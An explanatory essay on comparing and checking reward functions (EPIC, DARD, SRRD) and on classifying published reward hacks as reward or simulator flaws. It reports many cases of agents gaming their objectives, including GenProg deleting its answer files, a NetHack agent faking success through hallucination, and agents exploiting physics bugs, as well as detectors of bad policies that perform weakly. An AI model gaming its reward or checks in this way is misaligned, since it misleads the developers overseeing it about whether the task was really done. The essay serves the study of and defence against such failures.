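EPIC draws the action A from a chosen distribution over actions, and the states S and S′ independently from a chosen distribution over states. It therefore uses rewards for moving from any state to any other, whether or not the environment allows that move.

Suppose three states A, B and C have potentials 0, 3 and 6, with no original reward, no discounting, and an equal chance of drawing each state. The shaping reward for going from A to B is 3. The average reward for leaving A is (0 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3, the average for leaving B is (−3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 0, and the average over all nine pairs is 0. The standard form for A to B is therefore 3 + 0 − 3 − 0 = 0, as it should be for a pure shaping reward. Suppose also that the agent can move only from A to B, B to C and C to A, and that a mistake in the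 reward code gives 300 instead of 6 for going from A to C. No agent can collect that reward, but it raises the average for leaving A to 101 and the overall average to about 33, so the standard form for A to B falls from 0 to about −131.

EPIC's second step measures how well the two standard forms agree on a sample of transitions. With ρ for their correlation, the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

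This gives 0 for rewards that rise and fall together, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately include impossible transitions, because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible where the agent is later used. In their example, two reward functions lead to the same best route on a small grid where every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of them makes it worth taking a detour around a cliff that carries a 4-point penalty. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, but someone who only watched trained agents on the grid without slipping might conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

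They also prove a guarantee that carries over to other dynamics. Suppose someone trains an agent on reward R_B when they really want R_A. The loss, measured by the total of R_A that an optimal agent gives up, is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

Here ‖R_A‖₂ measures the typical size of the reward, and K is large if the sample gives little weight to transitions that optimal agents make. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions, K may have to be 40,000 if the sample is uniform over all conceivable transitions. If it is uniform over only the possible ones, K never has to exceed 400, but the guarantee covers only environments that allow no other transitions. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions and consider it wasteful to fill the sample with teleporting.

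"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" reports an experiment in which four reward functions were learned for a maze and the wall was then moved. Two of them had EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward. Agents trained on these in the changed maze scored −6.3 and −5.0, compared with −6.6 for agents trained on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents scored −22.7 and −29.0. This supports the claim that EPIC's results transfer, at least for a change of this size.

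Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward function has never seen a robot teleport across a room, so the value it gives for this is likely to be arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the dynamics, T, to choose the next states:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

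DARD draws S′ from the states that can follow s, and S″ from those that can follow s′. It then computes the same correlation distance as EPIC. In the ring, only B can follow A and only C can follow B, so the standard form of the reward for moving from A to B is 3 + 3 − 3 − 3 = 0, regardless of what the code returns for moving from A to C.

The restriction can still let in impossible transitions, because the last term pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′. For example, take the move from 1 to 2 on a line where an agent moves at most one place per step. State 0 can follow 1 and state 3 can follow 2, so DARD may evaluate the reward for a jump from 0 to 3, which the agent cannot make.

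Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, which simulates a robot arm. They designed one reward function to be wrong only on impossible transitions, where it returned random noise. They learned others from numerical labels and from preferences between pairs of runs. The distances below are measured from the true reward, using data from an agent that acted at random.

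| Reward function | EPIC | DARD | Score of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls, learned from labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Reacher, noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Reacher, learned from labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

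Agents trained on the true reward scored 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. The noise therefore did not harm training, but EPIC rated the noisy rewards as far from the true one. In Reacher, EPIC also ranked the reward learned from preferences ahead of the one learned from labels, although the preference-based reward produced a much worse agent. When Wulfe and colleagues added shuffled transitions, including impossible ones, to the training data for the label-based reward in Bouncing Balls, that reward's EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014. This is good evidence that the impossible transitions had caused the false alarm.

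These experiments measure distances, mostly on neural networks, so they don't show how often a bound on hand-written reward code would be a false alarm. A formula such as (x′ − x)/0.01 returns 2,000 for an impossible jump of 20, whereas a network might return anything, but the formula's designer probably didn't consider that value either.

DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same, and Wulfe and colleagues found it unreliable where neighbouring transitions all have almost the same reward, as often happens in robotics with short time steps. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that both EPIC and DARD become less reliable when data are missing. They took one reward function on eight states, added random shaping 1,000 times, and computed EPIC's standard form for the same transition each time. The result should be the same every time, and with complete data it was, but its standard deviation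 was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77 percent missing.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* proposes a replacement, SRRD, which adds terms to cancel the leftover shaping and relies more on transitions that are in the data. Assuming that few ordinary forward transitions are missing, the paper proves a limit on SRRD's leftover error that is half the limit for DARD. But a transition can be missing from the data because it is impossible or because nobody has tried it, and the data alone don't show which.

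### What it takes to dismiss an alarm

An engineer who dismisses an alarm because its input is unreachable is claiming that no policy can produce that input in the simulator from any allowed starting state. Agents have reached states that designers thought impossible, so this claim needs evidence beyond the reward code.

Testing provides some evidence that an input is unreachable. If the input does not appear in 10,000 independent episodes, its probability per episode is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. But this figure applies only to the policy that produced the episodes, and training shifts the policy towards whatever earns more reward. Ten years without an error is therefore strong evidence about control software in its usual surroundings, but weaker evidence about a simulator in which an agent earns reward for finding the error.

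Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward in their maze except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to. On data from random exploration, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than for any of the four learned rewards. Yet an agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. EPIC detected the problem, with a distance of 0.397, only on data that mixed expert and random behaviour, in which the agent got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

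Using a model of the dynamics also requires evidence, since the model can be wrong. When Wulfe and colleagues replaced Reacher's simulator with a learned model, DARD's distance for the label-based reward on expert data fell from 0.184 to 0.143. They attributed the drop to small errors in the predicted states and warned that such errors can make different rewards look equivalent.

Keeping every alarm is impractical. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that if 5 percent of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines gave false alarms, showing by hand that no error was possible would take several person-years. Someone has to decide which alarms to drop, but a false alarm can look like a real one. In BIND, an alarm about a length greater than the size of the memory beside it was false. Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL vulnerability discovered in 2014, also involved a length that did not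 match the data, but that length came from outside and OpenSSL did not check it. Ramos and Engler therefore designed their tool on the assumption that whoever sends a network packet can choose any value in it. With that rule, the tool detected Heartbleed in an old version of OpenSSL.

If an engineer writes the reason for dismissing an error as an explicit condition, others can test that condition against the environment. The line about lengths in BIND stated one condition for dismissing 623 errors. If it were false, all 623 would need to be checked again.

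## How many known reward hacks come from the reward and how many from the environment?

Published collections of reward hacks in games, simulated robots and evolved systems contain about as many caused by reward flaws as by environment flaws. These counts can't be used to estimate how often either kind occurs, because the collections are not random samples and may favor hacks that make good stories. Nobody has recorded how many training runs produced no hack.

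Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered the cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by asking for anecdotes on mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. They write that researchers usually treat such surprises as obstacles, fix the bug and move on, so most cases are never published. They also find exploits of simulator bugs entertaining, which may help those stories spread.

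The examples come from digital evolution, in which a program creates many candidate designs, scores each one, and breeds new candidates from the best. The scoring code, called a *fitness function*, does the same job as reward code. Two of the four groups of examples are about hacks. "Misspecified fitness functions" has five titled entries, and "unintended debugging", where evolution exploits a bug in software or hardware, has six. Several entries describe more than one exploit, so counting each exploit separately gives roughly eleven in the first group and ten in the second.

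Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases. They list six under exploited reward and score functions and six under exploited environments. The other 14 concern superhuman play, scientific discovery and large pretrained models, and some of those are also hacks. Ten of the 26 come from interviews, papers and other public accounts, and the researchers involved supplied the rest.

An even split between reward and environment may understate how many hacks come from the reward. Lehman and colleagues believe that a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". They are judging from experience and give no figures. If they are right, many ordinary mistakes in fitness functions were probably never recorded as anecdotes.

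### Sorting a public list of 62 cases

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected a larger set of around 60 examples of what they call specification gaming, some taken from older lists and some contributed by other researchers. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of that list saved in April 2024, has 62 entries. The newest entry cites a 2021 paper, so the list covers almost no language-model agents.

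The list does not separate reward flaws from environment flaws. The sorting below is a new one, based on the list's short descriptions and, for some cases, the fuller accounts by Lehman, Dharna and their colleagues. A hack counts as a reward flaw if it would still earn a high reward in an environment that worked exactly as its designers intended, with the reward unchanged, and as an environment flaw if it would disappear. Cases that exploited the data, files or test procedure used for scoring are in a separate group.

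| What the exploit depends on | Number | Entries, by their titles in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: ordinary rewards collected again and again | 5 | Bicycle; Boat race; Overkill; Pinball nudging; Soccer |
| Reward: a measure that leaves something out | 17 | CycleGAN steganography; Dying to Teleport; Evolved creatures (falling, pole vaulting); Football; Go pass; Impossible superposition; Lego stacking; Line following robot; Long legs; Minitaur; Pancake; Program repair (sorting); Road Runner; Roomba; Running gaits; Tetris pass |
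| Reward: a learned or human judge that the agent fools | 6 | Goal classifiers; Reward modeling (Hero, Montezuma, Pong, Private Eye); Robot hand |
| Reward: a reversed sign | 1 | Text generator |
| Environment: simulated physics | 11 | Aircraft landing; Block moving; Ceiling; Evolved creatures (clapping, floor collisions, self-intersection, twitching); Gripper; Half Cheetah spinning; Hide-and-seek; Wall Sensor Stack |
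| Environment: a game's software or rules | 11 | Eurisko (fleet); Montezuma's Revenge (key, room); Player Disappearance; Qbert (cliff, million); Sonic; Strategy game beta testing; Superweapons; Tic-tac-toe memory bomb; Walking up walls |
| Environment: artificial life, learned models, hardware | 6 | Evolved creatures (suffocation); Indolent Cannibals; Model-based planner; World Models; Logic gate; Oscillator |
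| Scoring process or data | 5 | Data order (mushrooms); Eurisko (authorship); Playing dumb; Program repair (files); Timing attack |

The count is 29 reward flaws, 28 environment flaws and 5 cases in the separate group. In all five, the program could read or change something that should have been out of its reach. In one, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the experiment always alternated the two, so the networks ignored the objects and reversed their last answer. If these five cases count as environment flaws, that total rises to 33 and the reward total stays at 29.

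At least a dozen entries could reasonably move. Six of the 29 reward flaws might belong with the environment:

- In Football, the player faces only a goalkeeper and kicks the ball out of play. The goalkeeper has to leave the goal to throw it in, and the player then has a clear shot. This follows the rules of the game, but the designers could have ended the episode when the ball went out.
- In Go pass, a program learns to pass forever, because passing is an allowed move.
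- In Tetris pass, a program pauses the game indefinitely to avoid losing. The pause button works as intended.
- In Pinball nudging, the agent shakes the table to roll the ball back and forth over a valuable switch. Nudging is part of the game, but the penalty for tilting the table never applies.
- In Roomba, the reward penalises contact with the bumper sensors, and the robot learns to drive backwards because it has no bumpers at the back.
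- In Impossible superposition, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon puts every atom at the same point. The fault is in a physics model, but the only use of that model was to calculate the score.

Six of the environment flaws could move the other way:

- In Block moving, a robot arm that should slide a block to a target moves the whole table.
- In Eurisko (fleet), a program wins a war game with a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships, which the rules allowed.
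- In Indolent Cannibals, simulated creatures live by eating their own young, because giving birth costs no energy. The simulation has no explicit reward function at all.
- In Montezuma's Revenge (key), the agent makes a key reappear, and the list itself adds that this may be a feature of the game.
- In Qbert (cliff), the agent repeatedly lures an enemy off the edge and follows it. According to the list, this earns enough points for an extra life each time. Lehman and colleagues instead report a known bug, which stops the game from counting the fall as a lost life.
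- In Oscillator, evolution built a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Dharna and colleagues file the case under the environment, but the fitness function also gave credit for amplified noise.

The list contains between 23 and 35 reward flaws, or 37 to 56 percent of its entries, depending on how these twelve are classified. The totals also depend on how the list divides its cases. Hide-and-seek is one entry but covers four exploits, while one paper on learned rewards supplied three entries.

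The three collections overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Fourteen of the list's 62 entries are credited to Lehman and colleagues, and the list also includes six of the twelve cases that Dharna and colleagues attribute to the reward or the environment. All six are classified the same way in both collections. We can reasonably conclude that both kinds of hack are common in this literature, but not that either is more common.

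### Would a bound over all inputs have raised an alarm?

For most of the reward hacks on the list, it would not have helped to calculate the largest reward the code could return for any input and flag it if it was well above what the intended behaviour could earn.

It would have missed CoastRunners (listed as "Boat race") and the other four hacks that collect ordinary rewards repeatedly. In Soccer, for instance, the designers rewarded a robot for touching the ball, and the robot learned to vibrate next to the ball and touch it as fast as possible.

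Many of the 17 incomplete measures would also have passed, because the hack earns the same reward as a proper solution. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, had to fix a sorting program whose tests checked whether the output was in order. It made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. A correct program would also have earned full marks, so checking the maximum score would not have exposed the hack. As with the flipped Lego brick, a more specific search of the scoring code could have found the flaw by looking for outputs that get full marks but don't contain the same numbers as the input.

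When the reward measured an open-ended quantity, such as speed or height, its bound over all inputs would have been very large or infinite. That would have been a warning, but it wouldn't have identified the hack. For example, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground, hoping they would learn to walk, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. The reward for falling was an ordinary speed, far below any such bound.

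A check on the reward's range would probably have missed the reversed sign too, because if a reward lies between −1 and 1, so does its negative. In Text generator, a code change flipped the sign of the reward and of a penalty meant to keep the text natural, and the model learned to write fluent obscenities. Scoring one good text and one bad one would have exposed the error.

When a neural network computes the reward, the result of checking the code alone depends on whether the network's output has a fixed range. In Goal classifiers, the reward was the probability that the robot had pushed an object onto a marker. It could never exceed 1, and the robot got 1.0 by holding its arm in a peculiar position. A network without a fixed output range might have a very high bound, but the bound would not show which images an agent could produce.

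Among the 28 environment flaws, about seven involve an open-ended physical quantity: Ceiling, Half Cheetah spinning, Sonic, and the four creatures that clap, twitch, clip through themselves or sink into the floor. A check of the reward code would have produced a warning for most of these, but it would have produced the same warning without the bug, so the engineer would still not know whether the environment could reach the extreme values.

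Most of the other environment hacks score no higher than a legitimate success. In Aircraft landing, an evolved controller was supposed to bring a plane to a smooth stop. Instead, it made a force calculation overflow, and the simulator recorded the huge force as zero. The controller received the perfect score that the designers intended for a landing with no stress. An analyser that looks for overflow could have caught this, but only by checking the simulator's code.

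A bound on a game score can also fail because the score counter rolls over. The counter in the Atari game Q\*bert goes no higher than 99,999, so an engineer might have assumed that an episode could earn no more than that. An evolved agent found a bug that made the platforms blink and rapidly added points. The counter rolled over repeatedly, and the best known score rose from around 24,000 to almost a million.

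In the five cases that involve scoring or data, the hack usually earns the same as a perfect answer, so the maximum would again look normal. But one of these hacks would have been visible in the scoring code. In another experiment with GenProg, the fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. An analysis that covered every input would have shown that a missing file earns full marks. An engineer could easily have dismissed this as impossible because the files were there when the experiment began, but the environment allowed candidates to delete them.

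A bound over all inputs would have given a clear and accurate warning in the carbon-atom case. Physicists supplied an energy model and wanted a stable new structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The search used the model to score whole arrangements of atoms and did not have to reach them through a sequence of moves. Any arrangement the program can represent is therefore reachable, and M_reach equals M_all. A sound lower bound on the energy would have been at least as low as the impossibly low values that the search later found.

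The same reasoning applies to other design problems that Lehman and colleagues describe. An evolutionary algorithm produced an optical system twice as good as the best known designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had set a limit on lens thickness.

### Deciding by what was repaired

Dharna and colleagues classify reward hacks partly by the fix each one needs. A reward flaw generally requires a change to the reward, while an environment flaw usually requires a bug fix or an explicit constraint. This distinction is practical, but researchers can often fix the same hack by changing either the reward or the environment.

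Two cases from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge show the difficulty. In the one that Dharna and colleagues classify under the reward, agents let enemy shields recover so that they could damage them again. In the other, agents trained without shaping rewards learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle quite competently, so the rewards rose, which looked like progress to the researchers.

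The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player could not step in, so Dharna and colleagues attribute the case to the environment. They add that they would have attributed it to the reward if the fix had been a penalty for handing over control. In Hide-and-seek, the world had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever. The Hide-and-seek researchers added both boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area, and Dharna and colleagues say this case could have gone in either group.

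The table lists one possible repair to the reward and one to the environment for each of these cases and for two others that combine both kinds of flaw. Some of the repairs are hypothetical.

| Hack | Possible change to the reward | Possible change to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Letting shields recover | Pay for each unit's shield damage only once | Turn off shield recovery |
| Leaving the controlled area | Penalise handing over control | Keep the built-in player from taking over |
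| Running away forever | Penalise leaving the play area | Add boundaries |
| Hallucinating the Oracle in NetHack | Check which character is really there | Remove hallucination from the game |
| Phantom crafting in Minecraft | Pay for crafting events | Fix the inventory glitch |

Every hack in the table could be repaired in either the reward or the environment, so the existence of a repair doesn't show which one is at fault. The repair the researchers chose may only show which change was easier. The list is therefore sorted by how the environment was meant to work. Shields were supposed to recover, so an agent that lets them recover is exploiting a reward flaw. The benchmark was supposed to keep the agents in control of their units, so leaving the controlled area exploits an environment flaw, and would do so even if the researchers had fixed it with a penalty. This rule requires someone to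 know what was intended, and nobody seems sure whether the key in Montezuma's Revenge was meant to reappear.

In the NetHack case, the task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives between levels 4 and 9 of the dungeon. Earlier methods often failed. Researchers built an additional reward from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress, and their agent was then credited with success in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts. When they watched it play, they saw that it never left the first level. It hunted, killed and ate a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate. While the player hallucinates, each monster on the screen takes on a new random appearance at every step. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward code recorded a success.

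That coincidence becomes likely if the agent waits long enough. Suppose that the game picks from 400 appearances with equal probability (an invented figure) and that one monster stays next to the agent. The chance that it has looked like the Oracle at least once after k steps is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{400}\right)^{k}$$

This is about 63 percent after 400 steps and 92 percent after 1,000.

Hallucination is a deliberate part of NetHack, so by the rule this is a reward flaw. One precondition of the reward code was that the character on the screen was the one actually there. A programmer who read only the code would have to know NetHack well to see how an agent could violate it. A bound on the reward would not have helped, because the false success earned the same reward as a real one. Previous algorithms had been trained on this task without finding the trick, so the lack of earlier exploits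 was poor evidence that the reward was safe.

The Minecraft hack needed one mistake in the game and another in the reward code. OpenAI researchers trained agents to play with a keyboard and mouse, and rewarded them for obtaining items such as a crafting table. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use the item, and the game doesn't record a crafting event. The reward code checked the inventory, so it counted the item as obtained.

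This is an environment flaw under the rule, because the hack would vanish from a game without the glitch. But it would also vanish if the reward code had rewarded crafting events. Dharna and colleagues discuss this case and the NetHack one among the cases that involve large pretrained models, not in their groups for rewards and environments.

Phantom crafting is also unusual because honest play earns more than the hack. The fake item gives an immediate reward, but without a real crafting table the agent can't make a pickaxe or anything that comes later. Someone who calculated which strategy earns the most reward in this game would therefore have found honest crafting, and might have missed the hack. The result also depended on earlier training. An agent pretrained on a wide range of human play fell for the fake items, while one that also specialised in the first few minutes of human games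 did not. The researchers think this is because the second agent could already gather materials and make simple tools.

### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

Krakovna and colleagues treat both kinds as misspecification, because they count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. They discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had made a false assumption about the simulator's physics, and they call the underlying problem "a failure of abstraction". They compare this with a system that manages real traffic, whose designers might assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. The designers may never have stated or even thought of this assumption.

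A good explanation for both kinds of reward hack is that designers rely on assumptions that seem too obvious to check. In NetHack, they assumed that the displayed character was real, and in Minecraft, that an item in the inventory existed. An agent can exploit a false assumption about either the score or the world.

The source of a hack matters to the engineer who has to repair the task. A bug in a simulator remains when someone uses the simulator with a different reward, and a flawed reward function causes the same trouble when someone copies it to another simulator. The two kinds of fault also require different evidence. By the count above, 33 of the 62 known hacks depend on a bug, an omission or a leak outside the reward formula, so examining the formula alone, however thoroughly, would not show whether those faults exist.

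Fixing either the reward or the environment does not make the other safe. After the designers of the hide-and-seek world closed it off, the agents still found several bugs in its physics. The carbon researchers patched their energy model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point, but the next search found a result that broke a different physical law.

Even when the physics works, it can take more than one attempt to get the reward right. Peter Krčah bred simulated creatures to jump and got two reward hacks that a new physics engine would not have prevented. He first scored the creatures on the greatest height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked off,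 fell head first and swung its foot high into the air.

### An experiment that changed only the reward

An experiment can show what happens when only the reward or only the environment is faulty, which a collection of anecdotes can't. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept four environments fixed and deliberately gave agents the wrong reward. The environments were simulations of road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak and insulin treatment for diabetes, plus the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each environment and a total of nine flawed substitutes, called proxies. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured how well the networks did on the true reward.

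In one traffic task, cars from a side road have to merge onto a highway. The true reward favours short journeys, and the proxy favours a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while disturbing the other traffic only slightly. Larger networks stopped the car they controlled, so it never merged.

Some invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose that 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 slow to 27 metres per second, so the average is 27. If it stays put, the others continue at 30, and the average is

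$$\frac{19 \times 30 + 0}{20} = 28.5$$

The proxy reward is higher even though one driver never gets home. No car goes faster than 30, so a check on the reward's range would not flag the hack. The simulator is also working properly, since real cars do slow down when another car merges.

Pan and colleagues sort the proxies by whether they give the right goals the wrong weights, measure a goal by the wrong quantity, or measure a goal in only part of the environment.

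| Type of flaw | Proxies | True reward fell as the networks grew | The fall came with a sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measured in only part of the environment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 9 | 5 | 4 |

These numbers are too small to rank the types, but they show that a flaw in the reward does not always lead to a hack, and that a more capable agent may exploit a reward that a weaker one did not. Training length also mattered, as well as network size. For one Riverraid proxy, longer training eventually lowered the true reward, although larger networks did not.

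In most cases the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together, so a high correlation between them did not guarantee safety. Pan and colleagues also tested three detectors on five tasks. The detectors looked for bad policies by comparing an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each detector's score was the probability that it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

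The experiment doesn't show how common reward flaws are, because the researchers introduced all nine on purpose. It did, however, reveal an environment flaw they hadn't planned. One Riverraid proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better under this proxy, and their true score also rose, so it is one of the four proxies that did no harm. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. The plane survived without firing a shot and collected a high reward.

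## How do simulators make impossible-looking states reachable?

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates how objects move and what happens when they touch. It stores a state for each object, usually a position and a velocity, and advances everything by one short step of time after another. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, write a step as

$$s_{i+1} = TS(s_i, \tau_i)$$

Here sᵢ is the state after i steps, τᵢ is any outside force, such as motor torque, and TS is the engine's time-stepping function. An agent can reach any state that TS returns, even one that no real object could be in.

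Contact between objects causes many of the strangest results. Simulated objects can pass into each other, unlike real solid ones, because an object can be in front of a wall after one time step and inside it after the next. The engine then has to detect the overlap and push the objects apart, which can give them energy they didn't have before the collision.

### A block that bounces too fast

Give the sliding block a mass of 1 kg, and put a wall that acts like a stiff spring at each end of its track. For each metre that the block sinks into the wall, the wall pushes back with 100,000 newtons. In each step of 0.01 seconds, the simulator calculates the force from the current overlap, updates the velocity, and then uses the new velocity to update the position. (The motor and friction are too weak to matter during the collision.)

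Suppose the block is moving left at 5 m/s and is just touching the left wall at the end of a step. The overlap is zero, so the simulator calculates no force, and the block moves 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 metres into the wall. In the next step, the wall pushes back with 100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000 newtons, and the simulator applies this force for the full hundredth of a second. Counting movement into the wall as positive, the new velocity is

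$$5 - \frac{5{,}000 \times 0.01}{1} = -45$$

The block therefore leaves the wall at 45 m/s, with 81 times its original energy. A real spring of this stiffness would compress by only 1.6 cm and send the block back at 5 m/s within 0.0099 seconds. The simulator's step is slightly longer than that, so the simulator applies a single force for longer than the collision should last. With a step of 0.001 seconds, it recalculates the force about ten times during the collision, and the block leaves at about 5.02 m/s.

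The result also depends on how far the block has sunk in at the end of the step in which it hits the wall:

| Depth in the wall | Force during the next step | Speed on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1,000 N | 5 m/s |
| 2 cm | 2,000 N | 15 m/s |
| 3 cm | 3,000 N | 25 m/s |
| 5 cm | 5,000 N | 45 m/s |

After the rebound the block moves to the right, so the reward code returns 45, which is nine times the intended maximum of 5 but far below the bound of 2,000 from checking the reward code alone. The designer's invariant that the speed never exceeds 5 is false for this simulator. A programmer could read the simulator's code without noticing this, because each line models the physics reasonably.

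The bound of 2,000 is no longer safe either. The engineer calculated it correctly from the assumption that the environment keeps the block between −10 and 10, but the block has now reached −10.05. If friction does not slow the block before it hits the right wall, it could sink 45 cm into that wall and leave at 405 m/s. A third bounce could then send it off at 3,645 m/s.

Bouncing would not necessarily increase the agent's total reward, because as long as the block stays on the track, its undiscounted rewards still add up to 100 times the distance between start and finish. But if the code rewarded speed in either direction, an agent could get much more reward by bouncing than by driving normally.

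### Pushing overlapping objects apart

The widely used engines MuJoCo and PhysX handle overlap differently. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* that MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes an overlap over several steps. PhysX treats contact as hard and pushes the objects apart within one step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. Removing a 20 mm overlap within a 4 ms step requires a speed of 0.020 m / 0.004 s = 5 m/s, even if both objects were at rest.

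Zhou and colleagues studied a task in which a simulated robot places a can in a basket. In one run, the policy put the can inside the basket and released it. Within a single step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s and it flew out, although no part of the robot was touching it. A real can would have to fall about 25 metres to reach that speed.

PhysX had reported the can as inside the basket's wall when the two were not touching. Across 99 such events in this task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 mm, but the can typically moved less than 1 mm in the step where the overlap appeared. Zhou and colleagues traced the false contacts to a fixed threshold in the routine that measures the distance between shapes. The benchmark's version of PhysX treated any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as if it had no area, and small pieces of the basket's thin wall fell below that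 threshold. A later version lowered it to about 0.06 square millimetres. With that threshold, none of the 20 false contacts they had traced reappeared.

They then removed the robot and placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, near where the original run had gone wrong. They counted the can as thrown if it moved at 1 m/s or more and landed at least 4 cm away.

| Engine and setting | Positions from which the can was thrown | Typical speed on leaving |
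|---|---|---|
| PhysX, as in the benchmark | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, objects separate at up to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, objects separate at up to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, contacts respond 2.5 times as fast | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

Making the can ten times heavier hardly changed how often it flew out. More computation doesn't help either if the contact itself is an error. Giving PhysX more rounds of calculation to solve each contact almost doubled the can's speed, because the engine removed the false overlap even faster.

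Most of these events harmed the policy, but some helped it. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, one policy had 19 successful runs in which the engine threw an object. Zhou and colleagues replayed the same actions with a limit on how fast the engine could push that object away, and 10 of the 19 runs failed. The original success check had therefore credited results that depended on the glitch. There is no sign that the policy was aiming for this, but training against the same check would reward it.

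An episode can even begin in an impossible state. In LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that runs on MuJoCo, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states put objects inside the floor or a table, up to 37.7 mm deep. MuJoCo then pushed the objects out at up to 1.83 m/s without the robot touching them. They came to rest before the policy acted, and the policy's score barely changed. Still, an engineer who calculates the reachable set from the designer's intended starting states would be using the wrong starting states.

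### Errors that grow with speed

Evolved creatures have exploited the simulator's time step. Nick Cheney and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that adjusted its step length automatically to save computing time. According to Lehman and colleagues, it used shorter steps for robots with more cells, which were assumed to be less stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, so the steps were long. Between steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground without the simulator detecting a collision, and the engine then pushed them upwards to correct the overlap. This gave the robots free energy, which made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

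The sliding block's designer chose the length of its time steps, but Cheney's robots could change theirs by changing their bodies. A test with large robots would have used short time steps and might not have revealed a problem. The researchers raised the minimum robot size, increased damping at ground contact and adjusted the rule that set the time step.

In Karl Sims's swimming creatures of 1994, energy came from small errors that added up. His simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement. In its simplest form, this method assumes that an object's velocity and the force on it stay the same throughout a step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, each step then multiplies the energy:

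$$E_{i+1} = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E_i$$

Here h is the length of a step, and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. If the step is 0.001 seconds and nothing else adds or removes energy, a part that swings once per second gains about 4 percent in energy each second, which might go unnoticed. At ten swings per second, its energy grows about 51-fold each second.

Sims's creatures twitched small body parts quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. A designer who tested only slow swimming would have seen little wrong. Xiao and colleagues note that symplectic Euler, a variant of the method, preserves energy. The sliding block's simulator uses that variant, updating the velocity before the position, but its step of 0.01 seconds is still too long for such a stiff wall.

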